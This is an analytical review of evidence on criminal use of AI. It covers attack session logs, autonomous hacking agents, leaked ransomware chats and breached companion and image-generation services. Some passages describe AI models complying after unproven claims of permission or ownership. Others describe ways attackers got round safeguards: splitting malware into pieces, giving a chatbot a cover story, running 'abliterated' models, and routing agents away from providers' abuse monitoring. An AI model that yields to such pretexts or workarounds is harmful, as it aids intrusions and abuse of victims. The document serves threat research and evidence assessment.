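Many people in the corpus were looking for bugs, and some were probably doing nothing wrong. Companies run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. One operator had set up a workspace for a private programme on the platform Bugcrowd. Its instructions listed the hosts the operator could test, the hosts that were off limits, and the reward for each class of flaw, up to $1,600. The agent worked through the targets and produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Talos judged this person to be a legitimate researcher using AI to work faster, and saw several similar cases.

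Other cases were harder to classify. One would-be bug hunter asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, told the model to "be creative", and once asked it to plant a backdoor. Talos thinks this was a novice hoping to earn bounties, although an attacker could make the same requests. The model often asked for proof of permission, but sometimes went ahead after the operator repeated that the work was for a bounty. The Chinese-speaking operator described the work as a hacking competition while looking for ways to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. The agent reached recordings that belonged to a real service, so the claim about a competition was almost certainly false.

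The Brazilian operator shows why it may be impossible to sort people into two groups. The logs contain signs of honest consultancy, but also a failed attempt to guess passwords on a website, using about 1.9 million candidates. The model declined some requests, including one for a fake human-resources page that would collect passwords, and agreed to others when the operator claimed ownership without proof. A consultant can stay within their permission on one target and exceed it on the next. Anyone classifying these logs would need to label actions rather than people, and would need the contract or the programme's rules to do it.

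This difficulty affects what Talos can conclude about safeguards. If "most actors" includes legitimate researchers, then some of the compliance that Talos counts as failure was appropriate. Excluding those researchers might not change the conclusion, since the clear criminals also got help easily, but it would change the size of the problem. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, conceded to Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

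Hephaestus, a toolkit in the corpus, raises the same problem at a larger scale. Its makers built it for red-team exercises, in which a hired team attacks a company to test its defences. It divides an operation among more than a dozen specialised agents and can run from first reconnaissance to lasting access without human involvement. Talos found that its operators had compromised several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and that the models had rarely refused. A safeguard that checks one request at a time is unlikely to recognise the whole operation, and legitimate red teams use similar tools.

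### Five smaller finds

Other firms have published studies of single servers or campaigns that can be compared with the Talos cases. The earliest, AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), came out in February and describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into FortiGate firewalls through weak passwords. The DFIR Report's study of the Bissa scanner followed. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, covers attacks on governments and companies in June. Panwar (2026), writing for CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who ran several agents at once in July. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined an operator who used the open-source agent Hermes.

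| Campaign | Logs held | Models used | Confirmed victims | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | AI-written plans and code, operator's notes | Two commercial services, unnamed by AWS | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Planning, writing tools |
| Bissa scanner | Claude Code transcripts and OpenClaw logs, among 13,000 files | Claude | More than 900, by the operator's own records | Troubleshooting and extending the scanner |
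| Governments and companies (Hunt.io) | Hundreds of AI output files, among 2,431 files | DeepSeek, run through Claude Code | Two government systems, two Taiwanese companies, account data from a payment firm | Reasoning, reworking exploits, phishing pages |
| Agent fleet (CloudSEK) | Transcripts from several agents, among 142,262 files | GLM, run through other companies' agents | 8,996 websites, about 34 other entries | Running attacks unattended |
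| Hermes operator (Unit 42) | Hermes session logs, no Codex chats | Mainly DeepSeek | Data theft from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 systems | Choosing targets and attempting attacks, all unsuccessful |

The victim counts don't measure the same thing. One company can own several firewalls, and one hijacked website may matter less than a government database. Panwar counts 12,048 records of backdoors in WordPress sites, but these cover only 8,996 distinct sites. Panwar counted a targeted cryptocurrency firm as breached only if the files contained data taken from it, and set aside the operator's claims of success. The same rule would have been useful in the Bissa case, where the figure of 900 comes from a file that the operator had titled "confirmed hits".

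Stolen data can mislead in a similar way. The CloudSEK operator held keys or recovery phrases for hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets, but had copied most of them from the badly secured database of an unrelated phishing gang. A reader who saw only the total would attribute to the agents hundreds of thefts that the gang had committed.

#### Which model did the work

A report that names Claude Code does not always mean that a Claude model was involved. Claude Code is a program on the operator's machine, and the operator can connect it to another company's model. In Panwar's case, all agent traffic went through a server the operator controlled to GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Panwar thinks the operator wanted to save money and avoid the big providers' abuse monitoring. In the case Hunt.io describes, Claude Code executed commands and DeepSeek did the reasoning, which probably means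 that Claude Code was connected to DeepSeek's model in much the same way. If so, neither case is much evidence of how well Claude's safeguards work, and Anthropic's account records might hold little trace of either.

These reports also rely on different types of evidence. AWS inferred part of the AI's role in the FortiGate campaign from the style of the code, such as comments that merely repeated the name of a function. Style is an unreliable sign of AI use, because programmers can write such code themselves and AI can write better code. But AWS's main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the server also held detailed attack plans generated by AI, and AWS describes a request in which the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further. The DFIR Report had actual transcripts, which show a less dramatic role for Claude than the count of 900 victims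 suggests. Claude read the scanner's code, looked for the causes of missed targets, reviewed test results and documented the project. The scanner could then run without Claude.

Unit 42's case is the only one of the five that separates what the agent tried alone from what the operator did by hand. In a session on 7 May 2026, Hermes found 84 servers running a program called Langflow and identified one with a vulnerable version, but its attack needed a setting that was switched off. It then switched to another program, n8n, because a popular exploit existed for it. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed Chinese systems, checked about 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but couldn't exploit any of them because their forms required a login. The operator's manual attacks succeeded against 14 systems in all.

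Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks only narrowly failed, because they would have worked if the targets had had looser settings. But finding suitable targets was the agent's job, and it gave up on most of the 25,209 without checking them. The comparison with the manual attacks is also uncertain, because AI may have contributed to the ones that succeeded. The operator had let Codex work in the folders where exploits were being developed, and no Codex chats survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to this operator.

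The agent's only clear effect was to weaken the operator's own security. When told over Telegram to start a file server, Hermes started it in the operator's home directory, which exposed the operator's API keys, exploit scripts and session logs to the internet. Unit 42 obtained the files through this exposure.

#### The same attacker in two reports

Some of these attackers appear in more than one published report, so adding up the reports would count them twice. CyberInsider's *hacker used ai to breach 600 fortigate appliances across 55 countries* covers the same campaign as AWS, and names DeepSeek and Claude as models the attacker used. Oasis Security had analysed Hephaestus separately, and Talos notes that the Russian-speaking fraud operator it describes had also appeared in earlier reporting.

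Similar methods are weak evidence that two attackers are the same person. The Bissa operator and Talos's French speaker both used React2Shell to collect credentials with AI help, but neither firm has connected them. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) compares Unit 42's operator with the people behind a July attack on Taiwanese government systems, in which agents took over 85 accounts. Both used Hermes, but Tenable knows of no link between them and argues that everyone who adopts the same free tools ends up working in a similar way. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, another Hunt.io investigation, describes a server that hosted the remote-control program VShell. The servers in Hunt.io's June case, which also had a Thai government victim, hosted VShell too, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the program is publicly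 available.

In October 2026, the security firm SOCRadar published its work on the seven servers linked to INC and The Gentlemen, which is the closest thing to a second collection. According to Ahmed, the servers held stolen credentials, 46 builds of the gangs' file-encrypting software and the 8,257 AI messages. This collection includes a count, which Talos's lacks, but it covers a much narrower set of criminals. The same month, *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, by a developer writing as slabb (2026), cited a Reuters report of agents that breached more than 100 companies for about $50 each. This could be the campaign Gambit described, which had 105 attack projects against online retailers. If so, "breached" is too strong for most of them, since Gambit found at least 27 companies compromised.

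### Does skill determine the results?

Talos concludes that an operator's skill largely determines how much they get out of AI. Novices in its corpus made things that worked but that they could not improve, while skilled operators built platforms that surprised the analysts.

It rates programming and criminal know-how separately. It gives the bulk mailer "intermediate-to-advanced" for running email operations and "novice-to-intermediate" for software development. The credential thief and the cryptocurrency miner also get "novice-to-intermediate" for development, and "intermediate" for operations. All three ran large systems, two of them with extensive AI help. AI seems to have replaced much of the programming skill they would have needed, but knowledge of their trade remained useful. The mailer knew enough about email to see that a report of perfect delivery was wrong. The operator with the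 hijacked televisions had no comparable knowledge and could only complain that the tool didn't work.

Talos inferred skill from the same logs and code that show the results, so some correlation between skill and results is built into its ratings. An operator who asks vague questions and ends up with a poor tool looks like a novice, while one whose platform works looks like an expert. An independent measure of skill, such as the operator's work before AI, would avoid this problem. The published ratings also mainly cover the low and middle of the scale. Talos gives no such rating for the makers of Hephaestus, its best example of what sophisticated operators can do.

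There is a further gap between achieving more with AI and gaining more from it, and uplift measures only the gain. The Talos cases suggest that skilled operators achieve more with AI. They surely achieve more without it too, so uplift could rise or fall with skill. Suppose AI takes a novice from no successful break-ins to ten, and an expert from 40 to 45. The expert still achieves far more, but AI has added twice as much to the novice's total. Talos calls AI a "force multiplier" for skilled operators. Taken literally, this means that AI multiplies what a person could already do by some factor $k$, so that an operator of skill $s$ has an uplift of

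$$U(s) = (k-1)\,Y_{\text{without AI}}(s),$$

and somebody who could do nothing alone would gain nothing. The television operator, who got a working tool without being able to program, is already an exception. The OALABS novice, whose "vague, low-skill prompts" led to 14 breached companies in the words of Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, is a bigger one.

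The FortiGate campaign helps reconcile these cases with the Talos finding. AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium, yet the attacker reached more than 600 devices in five weeks and took complete password databases from several organisations. The attacker got into the firewalls without exploiting any flaw in them, and mostly failed when an attack required more than the simplest steps. The attacker's notes record patched services and closed ports, and after such failures the attacker moved on to easier victims. Low skill limited the attacker to poorly protected systems, but so many were available that the attacker still did a great deal of harm.

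So the evidence supports the claim better for the difficulty of an attack than for its scale. The claim may also be becoming less true as agents improve. In early 2026, the FortiGate attacker could not debug a failed exploit, even with AI tools. By September, the agents that attacked online retailers were compromising companies with almost no supervision. Talos names no model versions for its cases, so readers can't tell from its corpus whether the gap between novices and experts was already narrowing.

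## Leaked internal chats of ransomware groups

The internal chats of ransomware groups mostly record what members tell one another about AI, and seldom include the prompts found in session logs. They are useful because they show AI alongside the rest of a gang's work, such as hiring programmers and buying passwords. However, readers can easily mistake talk about AI for actual use of it. If a gang leader tells a programmer to try ChatGPT, the reader doesn't know whether the programmer did so, whether ChatGPT produced the code or whether the code worked.

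Outsiders have obtained records from four major ransomware gangs since 2022. *From Conti to The Gentlemen* (Cardiet, 2026) compares these records for the security firm Vectra AI and concludes that AI "moved from aspiration to operational". The leaks show ransomware gangs using AI, but they are much weaker evidence of a trend over time.

### The four leaks

| Group | Made public | Period covered | Messages | Suspected source |
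|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | From 27 February 2022 | June 2020 to early March 2022, with a gap of about ten weeks | 168,740 on the main server, 88,110 on a second one | Ukrainian researcher with inside access |
| Black Basta | 11 February 2025 | 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024 | 196,045 | Insider |
| LockBit | 7 May 2025 | 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 | 4,423, exchanged with victims | Unknown hacker |
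| The Gentlemen | 5 to 8 May 2026 | 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026 | 3,366 in 22 rooms | Unknown hacker, through a hosting company |

Two days after Conti's leaders declared their support for the Russian government over the war in Ukraine, an account named ContiLeaks began publishing the gang's chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) attributes the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher, while *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to an apparent insider. Both may be right, because according to Cardiet's article most analysts think the researcher already had access to Conti's systems. The two papers' totals for the main server differ by only 116 messages. Cardiet gives two incompatible totals, roughly 60,000 and more than 200,000.

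The Black Basta leaker, who used the name ExploitWhispers, claimed to be punishing the gang for attacking Russian banks. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* found no evidence of such attacks. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* quotes an Intel 471 analyst who could not confirm them either. It also quotes a researcher who thinks the leaker could have been a member of the gang.

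The LockBit leak contains no internal chats. Someone broke into the panel, the website where affiliates manage their attacks and negotiate with victims, and published its database with the message "xoxo from Prague". SecurityWeek reports that the same message had appeared a month earlier on the hacked site of another gang, Everest, so one hacker may have attacked both. Cisco Talos' *xoxo to Prague* counts 208 victims in the database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 51 of the negotiations and found that the affiliates followed a common playbook. A negotiator who used a chatbot to polish a threat would have no reason to tell the victim, so the lack of references to AI in these messages is almost no evidence of whether LockBit's affiliates used it.

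*The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026), by Ransom-ISAC, a community of ransomware researchers, traces the fourth leak to a break-in at 4VPS, a hosting company the gang used. A seller asked $10,000 for the data and gave it away three days later. The data is a small part of the gang's records. The chat rooms document attacks on 66 organisations, only eight of which are among the more than 400 victims the gang had publicly claimed.

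Analysts disagree about which channels leaked. Ransom-ISAC lists INFO, TOOLS, PODBOR (for choosing targets) and general as missing from the export, but Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes conversations from all four. Both teams count nine active accounts, so they probably read much the same messages, but they may have had different files or labelled the channels differently. The discrepancy matters for evidence of AI use because members shared their software in TOOLS, and any discussion of AI-written tools would probably have been there.

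### Black Basta and ChatGPT

Trellix describes in its own words how Black Basta members used ChatGPT. Abnormal AI's *Exploring Black Basta's Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* (2025) prints the messages, most of them dated, with translations, so readers can compare them with the two firms' conclusions. In several cases, the firms conclude more than the messages show.

The best-documented use was on the night of 21 February 2024. A member called NN had connected to a computer at a victim company while an employee was using it, and the employee noticed and panicked. NN told colleagues, "I quickly tricked ChatGPT and asked it to write me a fake letter". According to Trellix, the letter passed the intrusion off as a professional network check. Eighteen minutes after first mentioning the incident, NN wrote that the employee had thanked NN for the explanation. The account comes only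 from NN, but it includes NN's own mistake, which makes it more credible than a boast. The word "tricked" suggests that NN had to give ChatGPT a cover story, as the operators in the session logs did.

In April 2024 a programmer called mecor could not get a proxy server to run on a machine with an ARM processor. Trellix writes that mecor used ChatGPT "to diagnose and resolve the issue". In the messages Abnormal AI prints, mecor only mentions planning to ask ChatGPT and guesses that the program may have been built for the wrong processor. GG, the gang's leader, tells mecor to go ahead, and the excerpt ends there. Mecor probably did ask, since it would have taken a minute, but the excerpt doesn't show that ChatGPT found the fault.

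The most serious case concerns malware. Security software had begun to detect the gang's tools, and GG wanted the coder, YY, to rewrite them in Python. GG suggested using ChatGPT and, according to Trellix, submitting the code in pieces if ChatGPT refused. Abnormal AI writes that Black Basta "employed ChatGPT to rewrite malware", but the published messages contain only the instruction. Trellix reports that YY later asked GG what exactly to rewrite into what, which suggests that the work had not got far by then. GG's advice about splitting the code shows that the leader expected refusals and thought they were easy to get round.

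A fourth case may not involve ChatGPT. In May 2024 GG asked the negotiator, Tinker, to collect contact details of a company's staff for spam and phone calls. Trellix and Abnormal AI report that Tinker automated this through OpenAI's API. But in the Russian text Tinker writes that everything "gets automated" with "the new PNG", through "their open API". PNG could be a slip for GPT, and the date fits, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o two weeks earlier. Even if Tinker meant GPT, the message described what the new model made possible. When asked for sources, Tinker named LinkedIn and old spam databases.

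GG also shared an advertisement for a paid ChatGPT account and a link to the online marketplace selling it. Abnormal AI says such accounts were stolen and helped members hide, but the messages show only that they were for sale. Ordinary Russians also buy accounts from resellers because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. YY replied within a minute of the link that an account wasn't needed yet because there was "nothing to query".

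In October 2023, GG told colleagues to find out where to get WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals as having no safeguards. Neither firm reports that anyone found it. Trellix also lists paraphrasing among the gang's uses of ChatGPT, but gives no example.

### The Gentlemen and their choice of models

Three teams published analyses of The Gentlemen's chats between 13 and 15 May 2026, each highlighting different messages about AI. Check Point Research and KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) both report that the gang's administrator, zeta88, claimed to have built an admin panel in three days by having AI write the code. Ransom-ISAC's chapter on AI omits this, although it is the most substantial use of AI in the leak. Affiliates generate their copies of the ransomware through the gang's panel, so AI-written code may have become part of the gang's business. Zeta88 showed the panel on a forum,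 which confirms that it exists, but the three-day figure is zeta88's own. Zeta88 also said that people who use AI to write code still have to understand and correct it, a caveat that an operator who only wanted to impress colleagues might have left out.

Members also compared models. Zeta88 preferred Chinese ones for coding and technical questions. Check Point Research lists the favourites as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and "Emi", while KELA lists Baidu's Ernie instead of "Emi". "Emi" is almost certainly a misreading of "Erni", because "rn" looks like "m". Zeta88 also told affiliates to ask an AI about the inner workings of FortiGate firewalls before asking in the channel. One screenshot shows an AI reply explaining in Russian how to email every user of Jira, a program companies use to track their work. Many office administrators must ask the same thing, so a provider that saw only this question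 would have no reason to suspect a ransomware gang.

The evidence that the gang used AI to negotiate is a single remark, and only one of the three teams, Ransom-ISAC, quotes it. In Ransom-ISAC's translation, Zeta88 tells a colleague, "GPT, Claude — we're playing negotiator. It'll write for you." Ransom-ISAC infers from the casual tone that this was established practice, but Zeta88 could equally be suggesting a prompt that tells the chatbot to play a negotiator. Ransom-ISAC also argues that AI lets Russian speakers negotiate in fluent English. However, its report reproduces a negotiation, apparently from November 2025, in which the gang writes, "We will never confirm that we was attack you". Nobody had run that sentence through a chatbot, so at least one negotiator was still working without one.

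Members also showed interest in uncensored open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own hardware, where a provider can't monitor for abuse. Qbit, another member, recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 that someone had "abliterated", meaning altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Ransom-ISAC takes the post as a sign of "active experimentation". But the post reads like an advertisement, with phrases such as "zero refusals" and "absolutely no restrictions", and none of the three teams reports that anybody in the gang ran the model.

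Gangs search stolen files for whatever will frighten a victim most. The member Protagor suggested renting processors from Vast.ai and having an uncensored model search hundreds of gigabytes of these files, but admitted, "I have no idea how to do that", according to Check Point Research. Ransom-ISAC's text also describes the idea as a proposal, but its timeline for April 2026 has the entry "GPU rented for data analysis", which makes the plan look as if it had been carried out.

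Some members were disappointed with the AI. Wick, who carried out break-ins, complained that nothing was working and that the AI was giving useless advice. A complaint like this is better evidence of use than praise, because Wick must have tried the AI and had nothing to gain from complaining. The leak also contains the gang's logo, and the file's metadata lists ChatGPT as the program that made it.

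### Did AI move "from aspiration to operational"?

Sorting the published examples by what they prove gives a more modest picture than the phrase suggests.

| What the leak contains | Black Basta, 2023–24 | The Gentlemen, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Output from an AI | None published | Answer about Jira, logo |
| A member's report of having used AI | Fake letter | Panel, preferences among models, Wick's complaint |
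| A plan to use it at once, or advice to a colleague to do so | Debugging, rewriting malware | Negotiation, questions about FortiGate |
| A wish, proposal or general remark | WormGPT, collecting contacts | Uncensored Qwen, sorting stolen data |

Both gangs used AI for some things and only talked about using it for others. Cardiet starts with Conti, whose chats do not mention AI. However, those chats end in early March 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Conti's members could not have used it or complained about it. The lack of any mention reflects little more than when the chats took place, and it isn't evidence of aspiration either, since the members expressed none. A fair test would need chats from a comparable gang that had access to chatbots and chose not to use them.

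Cardiet also writes that ChatGPT was "in daily use" at Black Basta, and supports this with four examples: the letter, the debugging, the malware and the contacts. The leak covers 377 days. Abnormal AI publishes messages from seven known dates, plus one undated exchange, and on three of those dates members only discussed getting a ChatGPT account or WormGPT. People rarely announce routine use of a tool, so seven is a minimum, and members may have consulted ChatGPT every day without mentioning it. But nothing published from the leak shows that they did, and the coder who had nothing to ask in April 2024 was evidently not a daily user then.

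Comparing how often AI comes up might look like a better test. Analysts describe about six separate exchanges about AI in the Black Basta chats and about nine in The Gentlemen's. Dividing the size of each leak by these numbers gives

$$\frac{196{,}045}{6} \approx 32{,}700 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3{,}366}{9} \approx 370$$

messages for each exchange, a nearly ninetyfold difference. Some of it is probably real, since models were far better and more numerous by 2026. But the analysts picked these examples because they were interesting and did not publish a full count. A person can read 3,366 messages in a few days, whereas SpyCloud's *Exposed Credentials & Ransomware Operations* describes a team that split the Black Basta chats into 24-hour blocks and had a language model filter them for chosen subjects. Zeta88 also wrote 1,891 of The Gentlemen's messages, or 56%, so an account of the gang's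 attitude to AI is largely an account of one enthusiast's.

#### Counting properly

Academic work on the Conti chats offers methods for a more careful comparison. Gray and colleagues wanted to know what each Bitcoin address in the chats was for. They read the ten messages before and after every mention, with a native Russian speaker on the team to interpret criminal slang. Three people then labelled the same 100 posts without seeing one another's answers, and the team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

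$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $\bar{P}_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Their score of 0.73 means that they achieved 73% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers could label every mention of AI as a report of use, an instruction, a plan or a wish in the same way. Disagreements over remarks like zeta88's about negotiation would then show up in the score, and readers would know how much depends on interpretation.

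People in chats send bursts of short messages, so Cornell and colleagues merged rapid exchanges between two members into single episodes. NN's story about the fake letter takes up ten messages in Abnormal AI's excerpt, so a count of messages would give it ten times the weight of a one-line report. Cornell's team also found that a short observation period captures the busiest members but misses many quieter ones. The six months of Gentlemen chats could therefore leave out affiliates who used AI heavily but wrote little.

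Automatic sorting by topic would help less. In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) applied machine learning to the Conti chats and found five broad topics, such as business and malware. Only 4% of members kept to specialised discussions. A handful of remarks about chatbots would be scattered across several topics this broad.

#### The claim about malware

Cardiet writes that none of the four leaks contains AI-generated malware and that the gangs used AI for "language, OSINT, and code translation" (OSINT is research in public sources). But if YY followed GG's instruction and ChatGPT rewrote the gang's C# tools in Python, the new code would be AI-generated malware, even though a human had designed the original. The first claim is true only if YY never followed the instruction, or if "AI-generated" means invented by the AI from nothing.

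Ransom-ISAC makes the narrower claim that The Gentlemen's chats contain no evidence of AI-generated malware, automated exploitation of vulnerabilities or AI-driven movement through victims' networks. This fairly describes the rooms the team read, but it is weak evidence that the gang did none of these things. Programmers don't usually paste whole programs into a chat or label which lines an AI wrote, and the team believed that the TOOLS room was missing.

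Other records suggest that the chats may leave out much of the groups' AI use. The Aurora gang's session logs, from the same spring, show agents searching victims' networks for passwords. On servers linked to affiliates of The Gentlemen and INC, SOCRadar found more than twice as many AI messages as there are messages of any kind in the Gentlemen leak, though some may date from after April 2026 and some belong to INC's affiliates. An affiliate who gets an agent to do a job has little need to discuss it with colleagues. Members of The Gentlemen also knew that strangers might read their chats, because they had studied Black Basta's leaked ones.

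## Breached and exposed consumer AI services

Leaks from consumer AI services include users' prompts, sometimes millions of them, while the ransomware gangs' chats mostly do not. Since 2024, such leaks have come from companion apps, image generators and general-purpose chatbots. They show people making sexual images of real women, apparently without consent, and asking for sexual content about children. It is hard to tell how common this is, because the services where the worst material was found attracted people who wanted uncensored content, and the people who found the leaks usually looked at only a small part of the data.

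### How the prompts get out

Hackers steal some of the databases. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* describes how a hacker took a large database from Muah.ai, a site that offers "uncensored" AI partners. The hacker said the site looked badly built and that they began looking for weaknesses out of curiosity.

Other services leave their storage open. Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app, kept its users' conversations on Firebase, a Google platform for building apps. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the app's settings let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the stored chats.

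People who run a model on their own machine can expose prompts too. Many hobbyists use llama.cpp, a free program for running open models. It has a debugging function that displays the prompts the model has received, and its documentation strongly advises against enabling it on a live service. In March 2025 the security firm UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and could read prompts on 117 of them.

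Users also publish conversations, sometimes without realising how public they will be. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users share a conversation through a link. Search engines indexed many of these links, and web archives saved copies. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied nine AI services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. They found that some services give conversations a permanent web address with no access control, so an advertising tracker that receives the address can read the whole conversation. Several of the nine also sent third parties material from conversations, including titles, prompts and screenshots.

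### What a leaked prompt proves

A prompt proves that a person typed a request or a program sent one, but the model may have refused it, and an image generator may have produced something quite different from the description. An output is stronger evidence because the text or image exists, but it is hard to interpret without the prompt. For example, an image that appears to show a teenager may come from a request that mentioned no age.

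Fiction is also hard to tell from planning. People who role-play with a chatbot write as characters, often in the first person, so a violent or sexual message may describe a story, a wish or a real intention. A request for help finding a particular person's address would be better evidence of planning than any role-play, because the user could act on the answer outside the conversation.

Some outputs cause harm even if the user plans nothing further. A sexual image made from a real woman's photograph violates her privacy as soon as it exists. Many countries treat AI-generated sexual images of children as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if no real child appears in them. The legal status of written role-play about invented children varies more between countries.

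Message counts and user counts can also give very different impressions. One person can send thousands of messages, and a popular character can attract thousands of users, so 10,000 abusive messages in a database might come from as few as five users or as many as 10,000.

### Companion apps and image generators

Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their data has leaked, reports in *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) that the September 2024 theft exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with prompts for generating images. It describes many of the prompts as highly sexual and says many also described the sexual exploitation of children, but it doesn't give a number. Troy Hunt, who runs the site, wrote in *Weekly update 421* of "an enormous volume of requests" for child sexual abuse material.

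The 1.9 million addresses don't measure how many people made such requests, since they presumably include people who registered and never returned, and people who wanted only adult scenarios, as the hacker claimed to have done. But the leak is unusually revealing because it links prompts to addresses, and 404 Media found that many of these appeared to be personal accounts with users' real names.

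Have I Been Pwned's description of the data mentions prompts for images, while 404 Media describes prompts that set up chatbots to role-play the abuse of children. The database may have held both. A prompt that sets up a chatbot is a poor measure of use, because its author might have talked to the chatbot for months or never opened it again.

Kotaku reports that neither 404 Media nor the hacker could confirm that Muah.ai had generated what users asked for. Later research makes it more likely that at least the chatbots often complied. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in crime, used discussions on Muah.ai's Discord server to identify two of the models behind the service, both openly available uncensored models under new names. Subscribers on higher tiers could also choose mainstream models such as GPT-4, which were more likely to refuse. The study examined the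 service from outside and did not use the stolen data, and academic researchers in general seem not to have used it either.

Muah.ai's administrator blamed competitors for the hack. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* reports the administrator's claim that moderators delete all child-related chatbots from the site's gallery, Discord and Reddit. Users show their creations to others in those places, so moderators could delete every such chatbot there without touching private conversations. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* confirms that the site prohibited child-related prompts and had begun to remove them, but also found users trying to get around the rules.

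#### Images of real people

The GenNomis leak included outputs as well as prompts. *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (Fowler, 2025) describes an open database belonging to this South Korean image generator, which could swap faces and "nudify" people in photographs. The database held a combined total of 93,485 images and log files, though Tom's Guide's *AI image generator's data leak exposed thousands of prompts* puts the total at more than 95,000. The logs linked each prompt to the image it had produced.

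Fowler, a security researcher, looked at a limited sample. Nearly all the images in it were explicit, and many files appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children, including celebrities depicted as children. Other images seemed to show real people whose photographs users had uploaded for face-swapping. Fowler could not tell whether those people had consented, whether GenNomis had suspended the accounts involved, or whether users could still see the prohibited images. GenNomis's rules banned sexual images of children, so it may have blocked some images but kept the files.

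The available evidence is one experienced person's description of an unspecified number of files, and nobody can now check that description against the full database. Fowler does not download exposed data and never saves images that may be illegal, a sensible precaution given the legal limits on possessing CSAM. The folder of face-swaps disappeared before Fowler notified the company, and the rest of the database disappeared some days later.

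The same researcher found a much larger collection later that year. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, counted 1,099,985 images and videos in an open database belonging to the app MagicEdit. Nearly everything in a limited sample was pornographic. Some files showed the faces of adults or young people on AI-generated bodies, and others appeared to be unaltered photographs of real people, probably uploaded as source material. MagicEdit's privacy policy said that the app did not save real users' faces to the cloud.

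A leak from Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, offers the clearest evidence about the people in the pictures. Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025) reports that the service exposed nearly two million images and videos, along with women's names, workplaces and universities. The pictures included Snapchat screenshots and at least one yearbook photo. These details strongly suggest that the women were real and had not posed for this purpose. 404 Media's *A Massive Breach Reveals the Truth Behind 'Secret Desires AI'* concludes that people were making AI pornography of ordinary people "at scale". That seems right, but the number of victims or perpetrators can't be inferred from the file count, because the files include source photographs as well as generated images, and one user may have made hundreds of images of one woman.

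#### Later leaks

Several later leaks contain better data for research, though published accounts describe them only briefly. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* lists 144,000 email addresses from another generator of adult images, together with prompts, links to the results and the account that created each item. A researcher could use these records to count users rather than messages and to check what each request produced. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* describes a similar combination of prompts and image links from an AI girlfriend service. heise online's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai* puts the number of accounts at about 106,300 and reports that the data is circulating on a darknet forum.

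The largest set of companion conversations came from Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two apps made by the same Hong Kong company. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that more than 43 million messages leaked. The data contained no names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses, which could help somebody group messages by user.

| Service | When | What became accessible | Requests included? | Outputs included? | Information about users |
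|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | September 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses, prompts | Yes | Unconfirmed | Email addresses tied to prompts |
| GenNomis | 2025 | 93,485 images and log files | Yes | Yes, linked to prompts | None seen |
| Chattee Chat, GiMe Chat | 2025 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos | Yes | Yes | IP addresses |
| Secret Desires | November 2025 | Nearly 2 million images and videos | Not reported | Yes, mixed with source photos | Not reported; names of women depicted |
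| MagicEdit | December 2025 | 1,099,985 images and videos | Not reported | Yes, mixed with source photos | Not reported |
| Cuties AI | March 2026 | 144,000 email addresses, prompts, image links | Yes | Links | Account behind each item |
| My Lovely AI | April 2026 | About 106,300 accounts, prompts, image links | Yes | Links | Email addresses, a few usernames |

Have I Been Pwned's entry on Muah.ai mentions child exploitation, but its two entries from 2026 do not. The site exists to notify people whose data has leaked and does not analyse every prompt, so the omission may not mean that the 2026 leaks contained less of it.

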